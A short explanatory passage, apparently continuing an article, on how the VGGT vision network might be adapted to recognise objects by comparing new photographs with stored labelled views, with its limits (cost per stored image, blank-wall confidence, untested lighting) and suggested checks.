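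One way to turn VGGT into a recogniser would be to store labelled pictures of each object from many sides and pair a new photograph with each of them. The answer would be the label from the pair to which the network gives the highest confidence. Bonnen and colleagues did not test this method. It could suit a warehouse that must recognise particular products, though every stored picture adds another run of the network. It would be less suitable for general categories.

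Such a system would also need a separate check for pictures with no object, because it could estimate the depth of a blank wall with high confidence. The trials varied viewpoint and object similarity but did not isolate changes in lighting. A developer should therefore photograph the same products under several lamps, add pictures with no product in them, and compare the system's results with those of an ordinary classifier trained on the same stored pictures.
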